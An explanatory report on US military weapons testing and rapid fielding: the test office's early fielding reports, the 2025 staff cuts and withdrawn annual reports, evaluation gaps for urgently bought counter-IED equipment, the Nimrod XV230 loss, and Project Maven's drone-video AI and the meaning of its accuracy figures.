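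More recent evidence points to immature technology at the start of programmes as a cause of delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon's largest programmes now expect to take an average of just over 12 years to deliver a first usable capability. The reported reasons for delays included immature technology, faulty software and poor test results. The middle tier pathway is supposed to produce results within five years. Of the 40 large programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, and several ended without anything troops could use. The F-15EX fighter entered the same pathway with its critical technologies proven and reached full production within five years.

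## What did the Pentagon's test office say about systems fielded before full testing?

When the Pentagon puts a major weapon into operation before its tests are complete, the test office has to report on it to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The office wrote more than 20 of these early fielding reports between 2009 and 2016. The reports could not stop a deployment, but they described the fielded weapons' faults to commanders and Congress. In 2025 the Pentagon cut about three-quarters of the office's civilian posts, and in July 2026 the office removed the links to its annual reports from its public website.

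### What the law requires

The office's duty to report on systems fielded before full testing is in section 4171(b)(5) of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (section 2399 until 2022). For an ordinary major programme, the office reports when operational testing ends, and the Pentagon can't approve full production until the Secretary and the congressional defence committees have the report. Until 2006, the section required a report on an individual weapon only at that point, so a weapon built in small early lots could be used in war for years without one. Congress closed this gap in October 2006 by requiring the office to report "as soon as practicable" after a decision to put such a weapon into operational use or to make money available to buy it.

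The report must give the Director's opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The Director may add other information about what the weapon can do. Congress receives exactly the same text as the Secretary, with any comments the Secretary attaches, so officials can't tone it down.

An early fielding report always comes after the decision that triggers it. The law sets no deadline in days, and an unfavorable report does not require anyone to withdraw the weapon. The office has no legal power to shut anything down, CNN noted in a story carried by KTVZ.

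The office has more control before a test than after it. A major programme may not start operational testing until the Director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing. The contractor's employees may not help run the test, and a study based only on computer models or programme documents does not count as the operational test required for full production. The Director can also take a concern straight to the Secretary without anyone else's approval, according to the U.S. Code. These powers matter less once troops have the weapon, because the programme no longer needs a completed test to field it.

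### How many early fielding reports were there?

The test office's activity summaries for fiscal year 2011 and fiscal year 2014 name the systems:

| Fiscal year | Early fielding reports to Congress | All reports to the Secretary and Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4: torpedo software, a Navy satellite terminal, the MQ-8B drone helicopter, a version of the Mk 82 bomb | 31 |
| 2014 | 5: the Massive Ordnance Penetrator bomb, the Manpack radio, the Littoral Combat Ship, a submarine-hunting sonar, a torpedo defence system for ships | 22 |

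The office wrote a sixth early fielding report in 2014, on a radar carried by a tethered balloon, but did not send it to Congress. In his last annual report, the *FY 2016 Annual Report*, Director Michael Gilmore said the office had written more than 20 early fielding reports since 2009, or about three a year. The office oversaw roughly 310 programmes at a time.

Read literally, the clause about money would cover almost any programme that starts early production, because early production also uses procurement funds. The office would then have had to send Congress far more than four or five reports a year, so it evidently applied the clause more narrowly.

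Gilmore presented the early fielding reports as support for urgent needs in Iraq and Afghanistan. That description fits the helicopter countermeasures and small radios he listed, but not the torpedo warning systems, because neither the Taliban nor the Iraqi insurgents had submarines. A commander elsewhere may have urgently requested some of the naval equipment. The law requires a report whenever a system is used early, whatever the reason.

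The number of early fielding reports is therefore a poor guide to the number of urgent needs. The reports also leave out most urgently bought equipment. The Joint Staff validated 70 joint needs in under three years, while the office wrote 20-odd reports in seven years.

According to Gilmore, every problem the reports identified was either fixed before deployment or "made known" to the commanders who depended on the system. He was describing his own office's work, and he did not say how many problems were fixed and how many were only reported, which would matter to soldiers using the systems. Warnings can still be valuable, as when the office insisted on testing MRAPs against bigger bombs than the requirement specified and reported the weaknesses to commanders despite resistance from the Army, which led to design changes.

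### Four weapons and what testers knew

The Littoral Combat Ship is a small, fast warship designed to carry interchangeable equipment for fighting small boats, hunting submarines or clearing mines. The Navy sent the first one, USS Freedom, to Singapore in 2013, and the office issued its early fielding report in December. In the same fiscal year, the office approved a plan for the ship's first full operational test with its anti-boat equipment and another for testing how well the ship would survive damage, but it rejected the master plan for testing the ship as a whole. The Navy had therefore deployed the ship before the office had approved a plan for some of the most basic tests.

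The mine-clearing equipment did worse. It relied on an unmanned craft, the Remote Multi-Mission Vehicle, which broke down so often that Gilmore advised the Navy to cancel a planned operational assessment. The problems were already well documented, and he wanted the Navy to spend the money on improving the equipment instead. Both versions of the ship had received early fielding reports by the end of 2016. The ship still had its own chapter in the *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, more than 12 years after the first early fielding report.

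The test office sometimes recommended less testing, as it did for the F-35 fighter. In 2012 the Air Force and Navy told the office that they would consider using an early version of the aircraft, with Block 2B software, in combat. That version therefore needed an operational evaluation, which the programme scheduled for the summer of 2015. In March 2014 Gilmore recommended cancelling the evaluation because the software was late, he expected the evaluation to confirm that the aircraft would be of limited military use, and preparing for it would delay the complete version. The officials buying the aircraft agreed. In July 2015 the Marine Corps nevertheless declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat with Block 2B, with Gilmore's opinion of the aircraft but without results from an operational evaluation.

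The aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford did not come from an urgent request either. The Navy designed it around a new catapult, new arresting gear (the machinery that stops landing aircraft) and a new radar, and built the ship before it knew how reliable they were. With delivery due in 2017, the office estimated the chance that the catapult and the arresting gear would get through a period of wartime flying without a serious failure:

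| Period of flying | Catapult | Arresting gear |
|---|---|---|
| One day, 160 flights | 67% | Less than 0.2% |
| Four-day surge, 1,080 flights | Less than 7% | Less than 0.0001% |

If failures come at random, once every m flights on average, the chance of completing n flights without one is e^(−n/m). The catapult's 67 percent chance of completing 160 flights without a failure implies one failure about every 400 flights. At that rate, its chance of completing the surge without a failure is 6.7 percent, which matches the office's figure. The arresting gear's result implies at least one failure every 26 landings, or about six failures on an ordinary day of wartime flying.

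The office thought fixing the catapult and arresting gear would probably mean redesigning them. It could not estimate the radar's reliability because the programme lacked the test data, yet shipbuilders had already installed the radar. Equipment built into a carrier is much harder to replace than equipment on a truck, which a mechanic can refit in a few days, so concurrency was riskier here than with the MRAP. There was also less reason to accept that risk, since no commander was losing troops while waiting for the ship.

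The Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb for destroying deeply buried bunkers, was also fielded early, but it was held for emergencies. The office reported on it in October 2013, and the Air Force first used it in combat in June 2025, when it dropped 14 in Operation Midnight Hammer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. The office has since released the bomb from oversight. A fault in a stored bomb does not endanger troops every day, as a fault in a patrol truck does, but troops also can't discover it through regular use, so a weapon held for emergencies depends more on testing. Testers had almost 12 years to continue their work before the Air Force used the bomb in combat.

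### The verdicts in fiscal year 2025

According to the *FY 2025 Annual Report*, early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data for a full verdict in 10 of the office's 28 evaluations that year. The report's summary does not count early fielding reports separately. The office judged the testing itself in 26 evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason testing fell short was a lack of operational testing before early fielding. The proportions were similar to those of the previous nine years.

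Where the office did have enough data, it reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal years 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

One year's figures can't show that weapons are getting worse. If every system had the earlier 53 percent chance of passing on effectiveness, four or fewer out of 11 would pass about one year in five. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for the suitability figures, since at the earlier suitability rate, three or fewer out of 13 would pass in only about 6 percent of years. But the office evaluates different systems each year, and some are harder to build than others. The nine-year record is more informative. The office found only about half the systems suitable over that period, and MRAPs had often failed on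 suitability too.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to reorganise immediately. His memorandum said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and it estimated that the reorganisation would save $300 million a year. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the memorandum also ended contractor support within seven days.

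GAO examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026. The office had recovered to 45 posts by January, but unevenly. According to GAO, the cyber team fell from ten posts to five and then returned to nine. The land warfare team, whose area includes armoured trucks, fell from 19 posts to four and had regained only one.

The number of programmes under oversight also dropped, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the four years before the drop. Some of the 92 left the list because they had finished testing, been cancelled or merged with others. Even with the shorter list, the office had 3.8 programmes for every authorised post in January 2026, compared with 2.1 before the staff cuts. These averages include administrative posts, so action officers, who assess the weapons, had more programmes each.

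Other changes made the remaining staff less effective. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, managed the office's test data, and when its contract stopped, the staff lost access to the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work. More junior staff took over from the deputy directors, whose civilian rank, roughly equal to a two-star general's, had helped them in disagreements with the military services.

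GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. It made no formal recommendations, but suggested that Congress consider whether the law should require oversight of the middle tier pathway. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that pathway, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to cover more of them. Action officers worried that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live fire tests.

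### Have weapons with undocumented faults reached troops?

The best-known line in GAO's study reports the opinion of the test office's own action officers that there is a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". GAO did not identify any weapon to which this had happened. An August 2026 letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) attributes the warning to GAO itself rather than to the officers.

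The action officers had lost colleagues and had reason to dislike the cuts, but they were also best placed to know which programmes nobody was watching closely. They named electronic warfare as one area where the office now lacked expertise. This is worrying because the jammers had interfered with friendly radios, a fault that a specialist would think to look for. The absence of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because troops are usually the first to discover a fault that testers never recorded, and GAO finished its work about a year after the cuts.

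The Pentagon's strongest argument for the cuts is that the services run their own operational tests, so some of the work overlaps. A Pentagon statement in the CNN story said the cuts were aimed at "rooting out redundancies". Carroll Quade, then the acting director, wrote in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* that the office had kept its independence. He wanted to combine the tests that contractors, engineers and troops now run separately, and to use data from weapons already in service. GAO had made a similar point in December 2025, finding that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely did not provide for involving testers early.

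Combining tests could save months, but testers have to join each programme earlier and follow it for longer, which is difficult for an office with a third of its former posts. The services' testers also can't fully replace the office, because they work for the organisations that want the weapons, as Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, argued in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. The earlier finding that testing seldom causes long delays also weakens the argument about speed, though much of that evidence came from the test office itself.

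It is harder to tell whether the cuts save money. The Pentagon spent $58 billion over two decades on programmes it later cancelled, a figure Gilmore used to argue for earlier realistic tests. Those losses averaged $2.9 billion a year, so an office that prevented a tenth of them would save about as much as the $300 million a year that Hegseth expected from the cuts. But the office was fully staffed when those losses occurred, and nobody has measured how many more it prevented.

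Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to provide the analysis behind the savings and to reverse the cuts. They wrote that the department had provided no justification as of May 2026. By then it had also missed a deadline for telling Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing. Congress had already responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties.

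### The annual reports disappear from the website

On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon's test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has republished them. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Director Amy Henninger ordered the removal. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check, although on 17 August the files were still online for anyone who knew their addresses.

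The Pentagon said an adversary could use AI to combine unclassified details from many reports into a profile of American weaknesses. This is a reasonable concern about future reports, since a list of reliability failures across several radars, for instance, could reveal more than any single entry. It is a much weaker reason for hiding old reports, which foreign governments have had years to download and which POGO has put back online.

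The law also limits what the Pentagon can withhold. If the annual report is classified or restricted, the Director must send Congress a version that is neither. Another section, *Public availability of Department of Defense reports required by law*, requires the department to post reports to Congress on a public website "to the maximum extent practicable". This allows some exceptions, but the department had been posting these reports for years.

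The Pentagon has restricted the reports before. It kept them off its website for a time after 2001, although anyone could still get a printed copy. Tom Christie, the director at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He favoured putting the reports back online and classifying only the sensitive parts. In 2021 the office began producing a restricted version alongside a less detailed public one. The public version left out how many F-35s were ready to fly missions and which models did better, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it will reopen weapons testing reports to public* (2023). The Pentagon announced in January 2023 that it would reopen the reports to the public.

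The removal affects outsiders who check decisions about whether to use a weapon, including journalists and the families of troops. Commanders and Congress, who make those decisions, can still read the reports and their warnings. The public could also use the annual reports, which listed the early fielding reports by name, to find out which systems had gone into service early. Warren and Norcross asked for answers by 26 August, and Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported on 31 August that the collection still required an access card. A defence official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not make clear whether the public would be able to read the next annual report.

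## Did anyone check whether urgently bought equipment worked?

Most urgently bought equipment never had an early fielding report, so any later check was up to the military services, the regional command and the organisation that had paid for the equipment. Postponing a test is defensible only if someone eventually carries it out. In 2010 auditors found that the Pentagon often could not tell whether urgently bought equipment worked. The Pentagon's organisation for countering IEDs improved considerably over the next few years, but it still handed over some equipment without determining whether it worked.

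### Records that stopped at approval

The Pentagon databases that GAO had hoped to rely on for its 2010 review of the urgent channels did not record whether the equipment worked. They held 283 joint requests made since August 2004 and 21,864 Army requests made since September 2006. Staff had usually kept documents for the early steps, such as approval by headquarters, but they recorded little about funding, contracts and delivery. Many dates in the joint database showed when someone had entered a step, not when it had happened. Army staff closed a request 120 days after the planned delivery date if they had heard nothing, even though the equipment might never have arrived.

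GAO therefore relied on the 23 case studies that had shown how often funding caused delays. In all but two, at least some equipment reached troops within two years of a theatre command's endorsement. Both exceptions were requests for an experimental heat ray for controlling crowds, which the Pentagon never sent.

The lack of evaluations probably did little harm for most Army requests. Army officials estimated that 97 percent were for equipment the Army already had, which it didn't need to evaluate again just because a different unit wanted it. But if that estimate applies to the whole database, the other 3 percent come to about 650 requests.

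The Army assessed equipment it had bought urgently, including some for joint needs, and the Marine Corps was working on a similar system. Neither had a formal way to tell joint officials whether the equipment had met a joint need. In 2007 the Joint Staff drafted a rule to fix this, but the rest of the Defense Department would not agree to it. The combatant commands argued that they were busy running operations and that the law made feedback the services' job. The services replied that feedback should come from the combatant commands, as the users. Both had a point, since the commands could see whether the equipment helped and the services had the engineers to fix it. The Joint Staff tried again in 2008 and was still circulating a draft when GAO finished its review.

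### Angel Fire

GAO's main example of missing feedback was Angel Fire, an airborne surveillance system. In September 2006 commanders in Iraq endorsed a request for aircraft that could watch an area day and night, so that ground troops could spot snipers on rooftops and mortar teams beyond their view. According to GAO's appendix, the system took 357 days to arrive and worked only in daylight. The command withdrew its request in December 2008. In March 2009, 18 months after the first delivery, the four aircraft were still due to be moved back to the United States.

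In December 2006, nine months before delivery, the organisation for countering IEDs had concluded that the infrared sensors were too immature, so the lack of night vision was known without feedback from Iraq. It was still unclear whether a daytime system was worth keeping, and joint officials told GAO that the service responsible had not tracked how well the system worked.

Angel Fire may have been quite useful. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing USA Today, reports that it sent live images straight to troops on the ground, while analysts had to study the video from Constant Hawk, the system the Army preferred. Comparing the two in Iraq could have shown which helped troops more. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether the $34.5 million arranged for Angel Fire bought a helpful partial solution or very little.

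Feedback did lead to changes in other cases. The Marines began receiving a thermal rifle sight in July 2008, and after field trials they sent some back for a design change. Marine officials said opinions of the sight were mixed, whereas no one had recorded that much feedback about Angel Fire.

### Thirty-one organisations

In March 2011 GAO counted at least 31 organisations in the Pentagon that managed urgent needs or found equipment to meet them. Troops could send a request through their own service or through the Joint Staff. An earlier GAO review found that managers in one channel could not see the other channels' databases, so they might not know somebody had already solved the same problem.

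The Army and the Marine Corps, for example, ran separate projects to develop mine rollers, heavy wheels that a vehicle pushes ahead of it to set off buried bombs. Separate projects can be useful because the designs can be compared, and one may work if the other fails, as happened with the two bomb detectors in GAO's later study. But someone has to compare them, and GAO found that no senior official was in charge of urgent needs across the department. The Pentagon agreed to write common guidance and to consider merging some of the organisations.

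### What the bomb organisation did not measure

The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization had received more than $17 billion by fiscal year 2010. In July 2010 GAO published a study of the organisation's 56 most expensive projects from the previous two fiscal years. The organisation had labelled 26 of them, worth $1.5 billion, as overhead, which exempted them from its approval process.

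The organisation's distinction between projects and overhead was hard to follow. Two training efforts hired people to act out scenes from the war. The one with speaking roles went through the approval process, but the one with only silent extras was counted as overhead. A radar on which the organisation had spent $67.4 million was also counted as overhead, although projects above $25 million were supposed to need the Deputy Secretary of Defense's approval. Of the 30 projects that went through the process, 22 had missed a required step or lacked required documents. In 13 cases, the organisation released money before completing the outside review and approval required for expensive projects.

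These figures cover approvals and paperwork, so they don't measure how many projects failed. An extra without a speaking part may have improved the training as much as one with a speaking part. But poor records made it harder to evaluate projects later. For one project, officials could not find the starting date, the source or the original idea, all of which they needed to set a baseline.

More seriously, GAO found that the organisation had no consistent way to learn whether its equipment worked in the field. It measured its own activity, such as how quickly it answered requests, and sometimes ignored unfavourable results. At a general's request, the Institute for Defense Analyses compared the number of IED incidents before and after a project meant to reduce attacks was introduced, and found that incidents had risen in the areas that had it. Officials told GAO that they had not analysed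 the data because it would not demonstrate effectiveness.

The increase was a good reason to investigate, because an organisation that analyses only encouraging data will nearly always produce favourable evaluations. The increase does not prove that the project failed, since the fighting might have been getting worse in those areas anyway.

In May 2009, managers also stopped an internal oversight team from reviewing the organisation's tests, arguing that the testers already monitored themselves. A later internal audit found this self-monitoring was not good enough.

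### Better assessments, with gaps

The organisation then set up a division to make sure that every project had an independent assessment plan, and its analysts worked with units in the war zone to plan data collection. New software recorded when officials skipped a required step and prompted them for the reason. GAO eventually closed all nine of its 2010 recommendations as implemented. In August 2014 the organisation declared that it had fixed its weakness in assessing effectiveness. GAO noted that the organisation's projects were reaching troops faster and that their assessed performance had improved.

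The DOD Inspector General's *Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency Needs to Improve Assessment and Documentation* (2016), which uses the organisation's new name, examined how well the new system worked. It covered 95 projects from between October 2012 and July 2015, of which the organisation had ended 24 and handed 71 to the services, agencies and commands. The auditors concluded that the organisation's procedures were effective when staff followed them.

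For eight of those 71 projects, the organisation had too little data to reach a conclusion. These eight projects cost $112.5 million, about 7 percent of the $1.6 billion total for all 95. The director pointed out that the organisation had tried to assess all eight and had run baseline tests, but the auditors replied that those tests did not show how well the equipment performed. Another eight projects had no assessment. The auditors agreed that these did not need one, in some cases because a service wanted to finish the development itself, but nobody had asked the director for the required waiver.

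The other 55 of the 71, or 77 percent, apparently had a finished assessment when they changed hands. That is a good result for an organisation that had no consistent method in 2010. However, the fall from 26 of 56 to 8 of 95 does not measure the improvement, because the first figure counts projects that avoided the approval process and the second counts unfinished assessments.

The auditors traced the missing data to two failures outside the organisation. Joint Staff rules required the sponsor of an urgent purchase to assess it within 90 days of first fielding, a deadline extended to six months in 2015. The auditors asked for the assessments of four projects responding to joint urgent needs. The Joint Staff had none on record, although its officials had emailed reminders.

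The other failure was the loss of an Army test team. From January 2005, its members lived with units in Kuwait, Iraq and Afghanistan and collected information on new equipment. The Army ended this work in December 2013 as it reduced its forces in the region, and did not tell the bomb organisation. After that, the organisation's own staff gathered most of their information once units had returned home, from interviews, reports and tests in the United States. The organisation declared its assessment problem fixed eight months after it lost the team, which had been its best source of field data.

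In April 2013, the bomb organisation gave the Army an unproven software program called WRITE, which was supposed to collect and send information about IEDs. The organisation had spent $6.1 million on it and handed it over partly to avoid paying for the same work twice. The Army spent another $10.9 million over two years before deciding that the software was not worth its cost. Army officials told the DOD Inspector General that no unit had an operational requirement for it, which also made it hard to find anyone to test it. The auditors chose WRITE because Congress had asked about it, so it may not be typical.

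### Why is it hard to measure what works in a war?

Suppose attacks in one district rise from 20 to 30 a month after troops receive a new device, while attacks in a similar district without it rise from 20 to 40. The device may be preventing 10 attacks a month, even though attacks rose after it arrived. A before-and-after count, like the one the bomb organisation ignored, can't show whether the device failed or prevented a larger rise.

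New equipment can look worse than it is if it goes to the most dangerous places first, as MRAPs may have done. It can also look better than it is, because units are most likely to ask for equipment after an unusually bad month, and attacks may then fall whether or not it arrives.

Small numbers of attacks also make it hard to tell whether a device worked. Suppose a company would normally expect 10 bomb attacks over the rest of its tour and has only five after receiving a device. If attacks come at random, five or fewer would happen about 7 percent of the time even if the device did nothing. If four companies together expected 40 attacks and had 20, the chance of a result that low would be less than one in a thousand. Analysts therefore need records from several units, all kept in the same way.

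Officials at the bomb organisation told GAO that data collection was a low priority for units in the field, and that some projects had no plan for it because they were rushed. Equipment that automatically logs when it is switched on would spare soldiers some of the work of filling in those records.

The enemy also changes methods. Insurgents in Iraq largely gave up radio triggers after jammers spread, so a jammer that rarely had a signal to block could still have been effective. A finding from one year may be wrong the next, and a test team that leaves early will miss the change.

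Slow deliveries offer a partial solution. If a factory can equip only half the units in the first three months, some units have to wait. Drawing lots among units in similar danger would allow a fair comparison without reducing the number of troops protected. A commander who knows that one unit is in much greater danger should equip it first and leave it out of the draw.

### What should an evaluation record?

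Most of the missing information was simple, and much of it had to be written down before or soon after delivery:

| What to record | Question it would have helped answer |
|---|---|
| The original request and every known shortfall | Was Angel Fire useful enough without night vision? |
| When the equipment arrived, who used it and for how long | Did the Army meet the requests it closed after 120 days? |
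| Attacks and losses before delivery, and in a similar unit without the equipment | Did the bomb organisation's project have anything to do with the rise in incidents? |
| Breakdowns and effects on other equipment | Which friendly radios did each jammer block? |
| Who must decide whether to keep, change or withdraw the equipment, and by what date | Should the Army have kept paying for WRITE? |

The bomb organisation used three sensible verdicts, "proven", "proven with limitations" and "ineffective", and "insufficient data" became a fourth. Admitting that data are lacking is honest, but the verdict should come with a date for reassessment and a named person to do it. Otherwise the new owner may assume that the equipment passed.

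### When temporary equipment becomes permanent

Equipment bought in an emergency can meet the immediate need but be a poor choice for years of use. In Afghanistan, American forces needed guided parachutes to supply remote bases. As a stopgap, they bought 50 of a model called Screamer, which was available quickly but, officials told GAO, could not be supported over the long term. They then paid to develop and test a second model, Firefly, which could be released from twice as far away and landed more accurately. By June 2009, 200 Fireflies had reached Afghanistan.

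The Army did something similar with the gun on its Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured troop carrier. In 2015 a cavalry regiment in Germany urgently asked for more firepower, and the Army fitted some of its Strykers with a 30-millimetre cannon. The test office later reported that cyberattacks could degrade some of the vehicle's functions, mostly through weaknesses that existed before the new gun was added. When the Army decided to fit more Strykers with 30-millimetre cannons, it held a new competition instead of ordering more of the first design. In 2021 it chose a different turret, for a version of the Stryker better protected against mines.

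Britain's Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, is a more troubling case. It could not refuel in the air when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982. According to Brice (2022), a volunteer writing for the Royal Air Force Museum, Nimrods flew reconnaissance and provided search and rescue cover during the war. On 13 April the Ministry of Defence asked how quickly engineers could install a refuelling system. The Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)* records that a Nimrod with a refuelling probe flew 14 days later, connected to a tanker the next day and had clearance to use the system by 30 April. British Aerospace fitted a permanent version in about 1989.

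On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The government's independent review, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives the most likely cause as fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. An engineering summary from the Society of Petroleum Engineers explains that refuelling in the air made leaks more likely and meant that the valves that relieve pressure in an overfull tank could open in flight. The fuel source is not certain, because the review also considered a leaking fuel coupling a realistic possibility, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

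The crash is therefore probably linked to the refuelling equipment, but the review's summary lists three design flaws and does not attribute the crash to the rush of 1982. The flaws were in the original duct of about 1969, a cooling system added to it in about 1979, and the permanent refuelling modification of about 1989. The last change came about seven years after the Falklands war, so the engineers had no emergency to justify leaving the fire risk unexamined.

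The Ministry of Defence had another chance to find the danger between 2001 and 2005, when it and its contractors drew up a safety case, a document meant to identify and reduce every hazard that could destroy the aircraft. BAE Systems, which did the first two parts, left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified. The ministry's Nimrod team then wrongly rated the fire risk from the duct as tolerable. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the crash. The people preparing it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

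## How did Project Maven reach the battlefield within eight months?

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. It went from a memo to a combat theatre in just over seven months, partly because its managers treated the first days of use as a chance to find and correct errors. Correcting a fault in an MRAP meant refitting thousands of trucks, but Maven's developers could send out a new version of the software within a day or two. But the software did worse when its surroundings changed, as MRAPs had when they moved from Iraqi roads to Afghan valleys.

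### An order from the top

Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked for a demonstration before he approved the project. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, he saw a model that a start-up had trained on unclassified drone video for $120,000. It put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

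On 26 April 2017 Work signed the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). In it, he told the team to field technology that would help analysts get through drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), and to build it into existing systems in 90-day sprints. Congress provided funding two months later, and the software was in use by early December.

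Maven does not appear to have started as a joint urgent operational need. Work's memo mentions no request from a commander. His reasons were the enormous volume of data and the need to keep an advantage over capable adversaries. In July 2017 Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the team, said the department's "rapid acquisition authorities" gave it about 36 months to explore how to buy AI, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He may have meant something broader than the emergency purchasing power of that name. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) calls Maven a "rapid fielding" programme, but says its contracting followed ordinary purchasing regulations and rapid prototyping procedures.

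The project's speed probably owed much to Work's support, a tiny team and technology that companies had already developed. Allen (2017) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the team started with six people, none of them an AI expert. It reported directly to Work and had a steering group drawn from the Pentagon's intelligence office, the Joint Staff, the services and the department's lawyers. Work sent the test office a copy of the memo but did not name it as a member of the group, though the memo allowed for members to be added later.

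### How the software learned to label video

People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and the initial plan covered 38 classes of object. Developers then used the labelled images to train a neural network, a program whose many internal numbers are adjusted automatically until its labels match the ones people gave.

On new video, the software drew a box around each object, classified it and tracked it. A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then placed the object on a map, a job analysts had done by hand. Analysts corrected wrong labels, and the corrections helped improve the software.

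Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* describes the first trials, which used video from small ScanEagle drones at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. The software identified about 60 percent of objects correctly after a few days, and about 80 percent after just over a week and six updates.

The start was weak because the training video did not match the place where the team deployed. Developers had used thousands of hours of archive footage from the Middle East, but Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the new area might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that did not appear in some of the videos. If people in the training images nearly always stand on bare ground, the network may label any dark upright shape a person, and many bushes in scrubland have that shape.

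The problem returned whenever the software was used in a new place. Models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground, according to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. In Ukraine, the software struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

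### What does "80 percent correct" mean?

Raising accuracy from 60 to 80 percent cuts the errors in identifying 1,000 objects from 400 to 200, so the updates halved the errors in about a week. But a single percentage does not distinguish missed objects from false alarms, such as a box drawn around a bush or a wrong label on a car.

Here are three invented versions of the software, each looking at video that contains 1,000 real objects. Any of them could be described as "80 percent correct":

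| Version | Real objects found | Real objects missed | False alarms | Share of real objects found | Share of boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 50 | 80% | 94% |
| B | 800 | 200 | 3,200 | 80% | 20% |
| C | 200 | 800 | 50 | 20% | 80% |

Version B would exhaust an analyst with false alarms. Version C would seem reliable to anyone who looked only at the boxes it drew, even though it missed four-fifths of the objects. Which error matters more depends on the job. Someone looking for a hidden gunman may tolerate many false alarms, but a civilian the system misses near a target could be killed.

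The distinction may help explain why accounts of Maven's early performance differ so much. Allen reported in December 2017 that intelligence users strongly praised the software. According to Kraus's summary of Manson's account, special operators found it useless and disconnected it, and even after they had begun to find some value in it, more than half its detections were wrong. As version B shows, software can find 80 percent of objects even when most of the boxes it draws are wrong.

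The accounts may also describe different places, since Manson puts the first deployment in Somalia, not the Middle East. Allen wrote within weeks of the launch, whereas Manson had years to interview people who had used or built the software, so her account of the disappointment deserves more weight.

The Pentagon's figures have another weakness. In his public account, Shanahan does not say how many objects they were based on or how the team chose the video for scoring. If developers measured the 80 percent on footage similar to what they had just used to correct the software, that figure would overstate how well the software would do in a new area.

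### What did the team test before deployment?

Developers did do some testing. Allen writes that they gave early versions to analysts who knew the campaign against ISIS and who quickly told them when they were on the wrong track. In Texas Public Radio's interview *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says the team first ran the software alongside operations at forward bases without feeding its results into them, which let the team see errors before anyone relied on the results.

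Neither account gives the score the software had to reach before it went overseas, or says whether the team tested it on terrain excluded from the training set. Such a test needs only archive video. Developers label footage from several regions, train the network on all but one, and measure how far its accuracy drops on the remaining region. If the drop had been large, analysts would have known to expect something like the 60 percent they got.

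Later records give little more detail. The 2019 budget request lists time, money, realism, fidelity and transition among Maven's performance metrics. It defines "fidelity" as unity of effort across the Pentagon's intelligence organisations, not as accuracy. The list was not complete, so the team may have tracked accuracy elsewhere.

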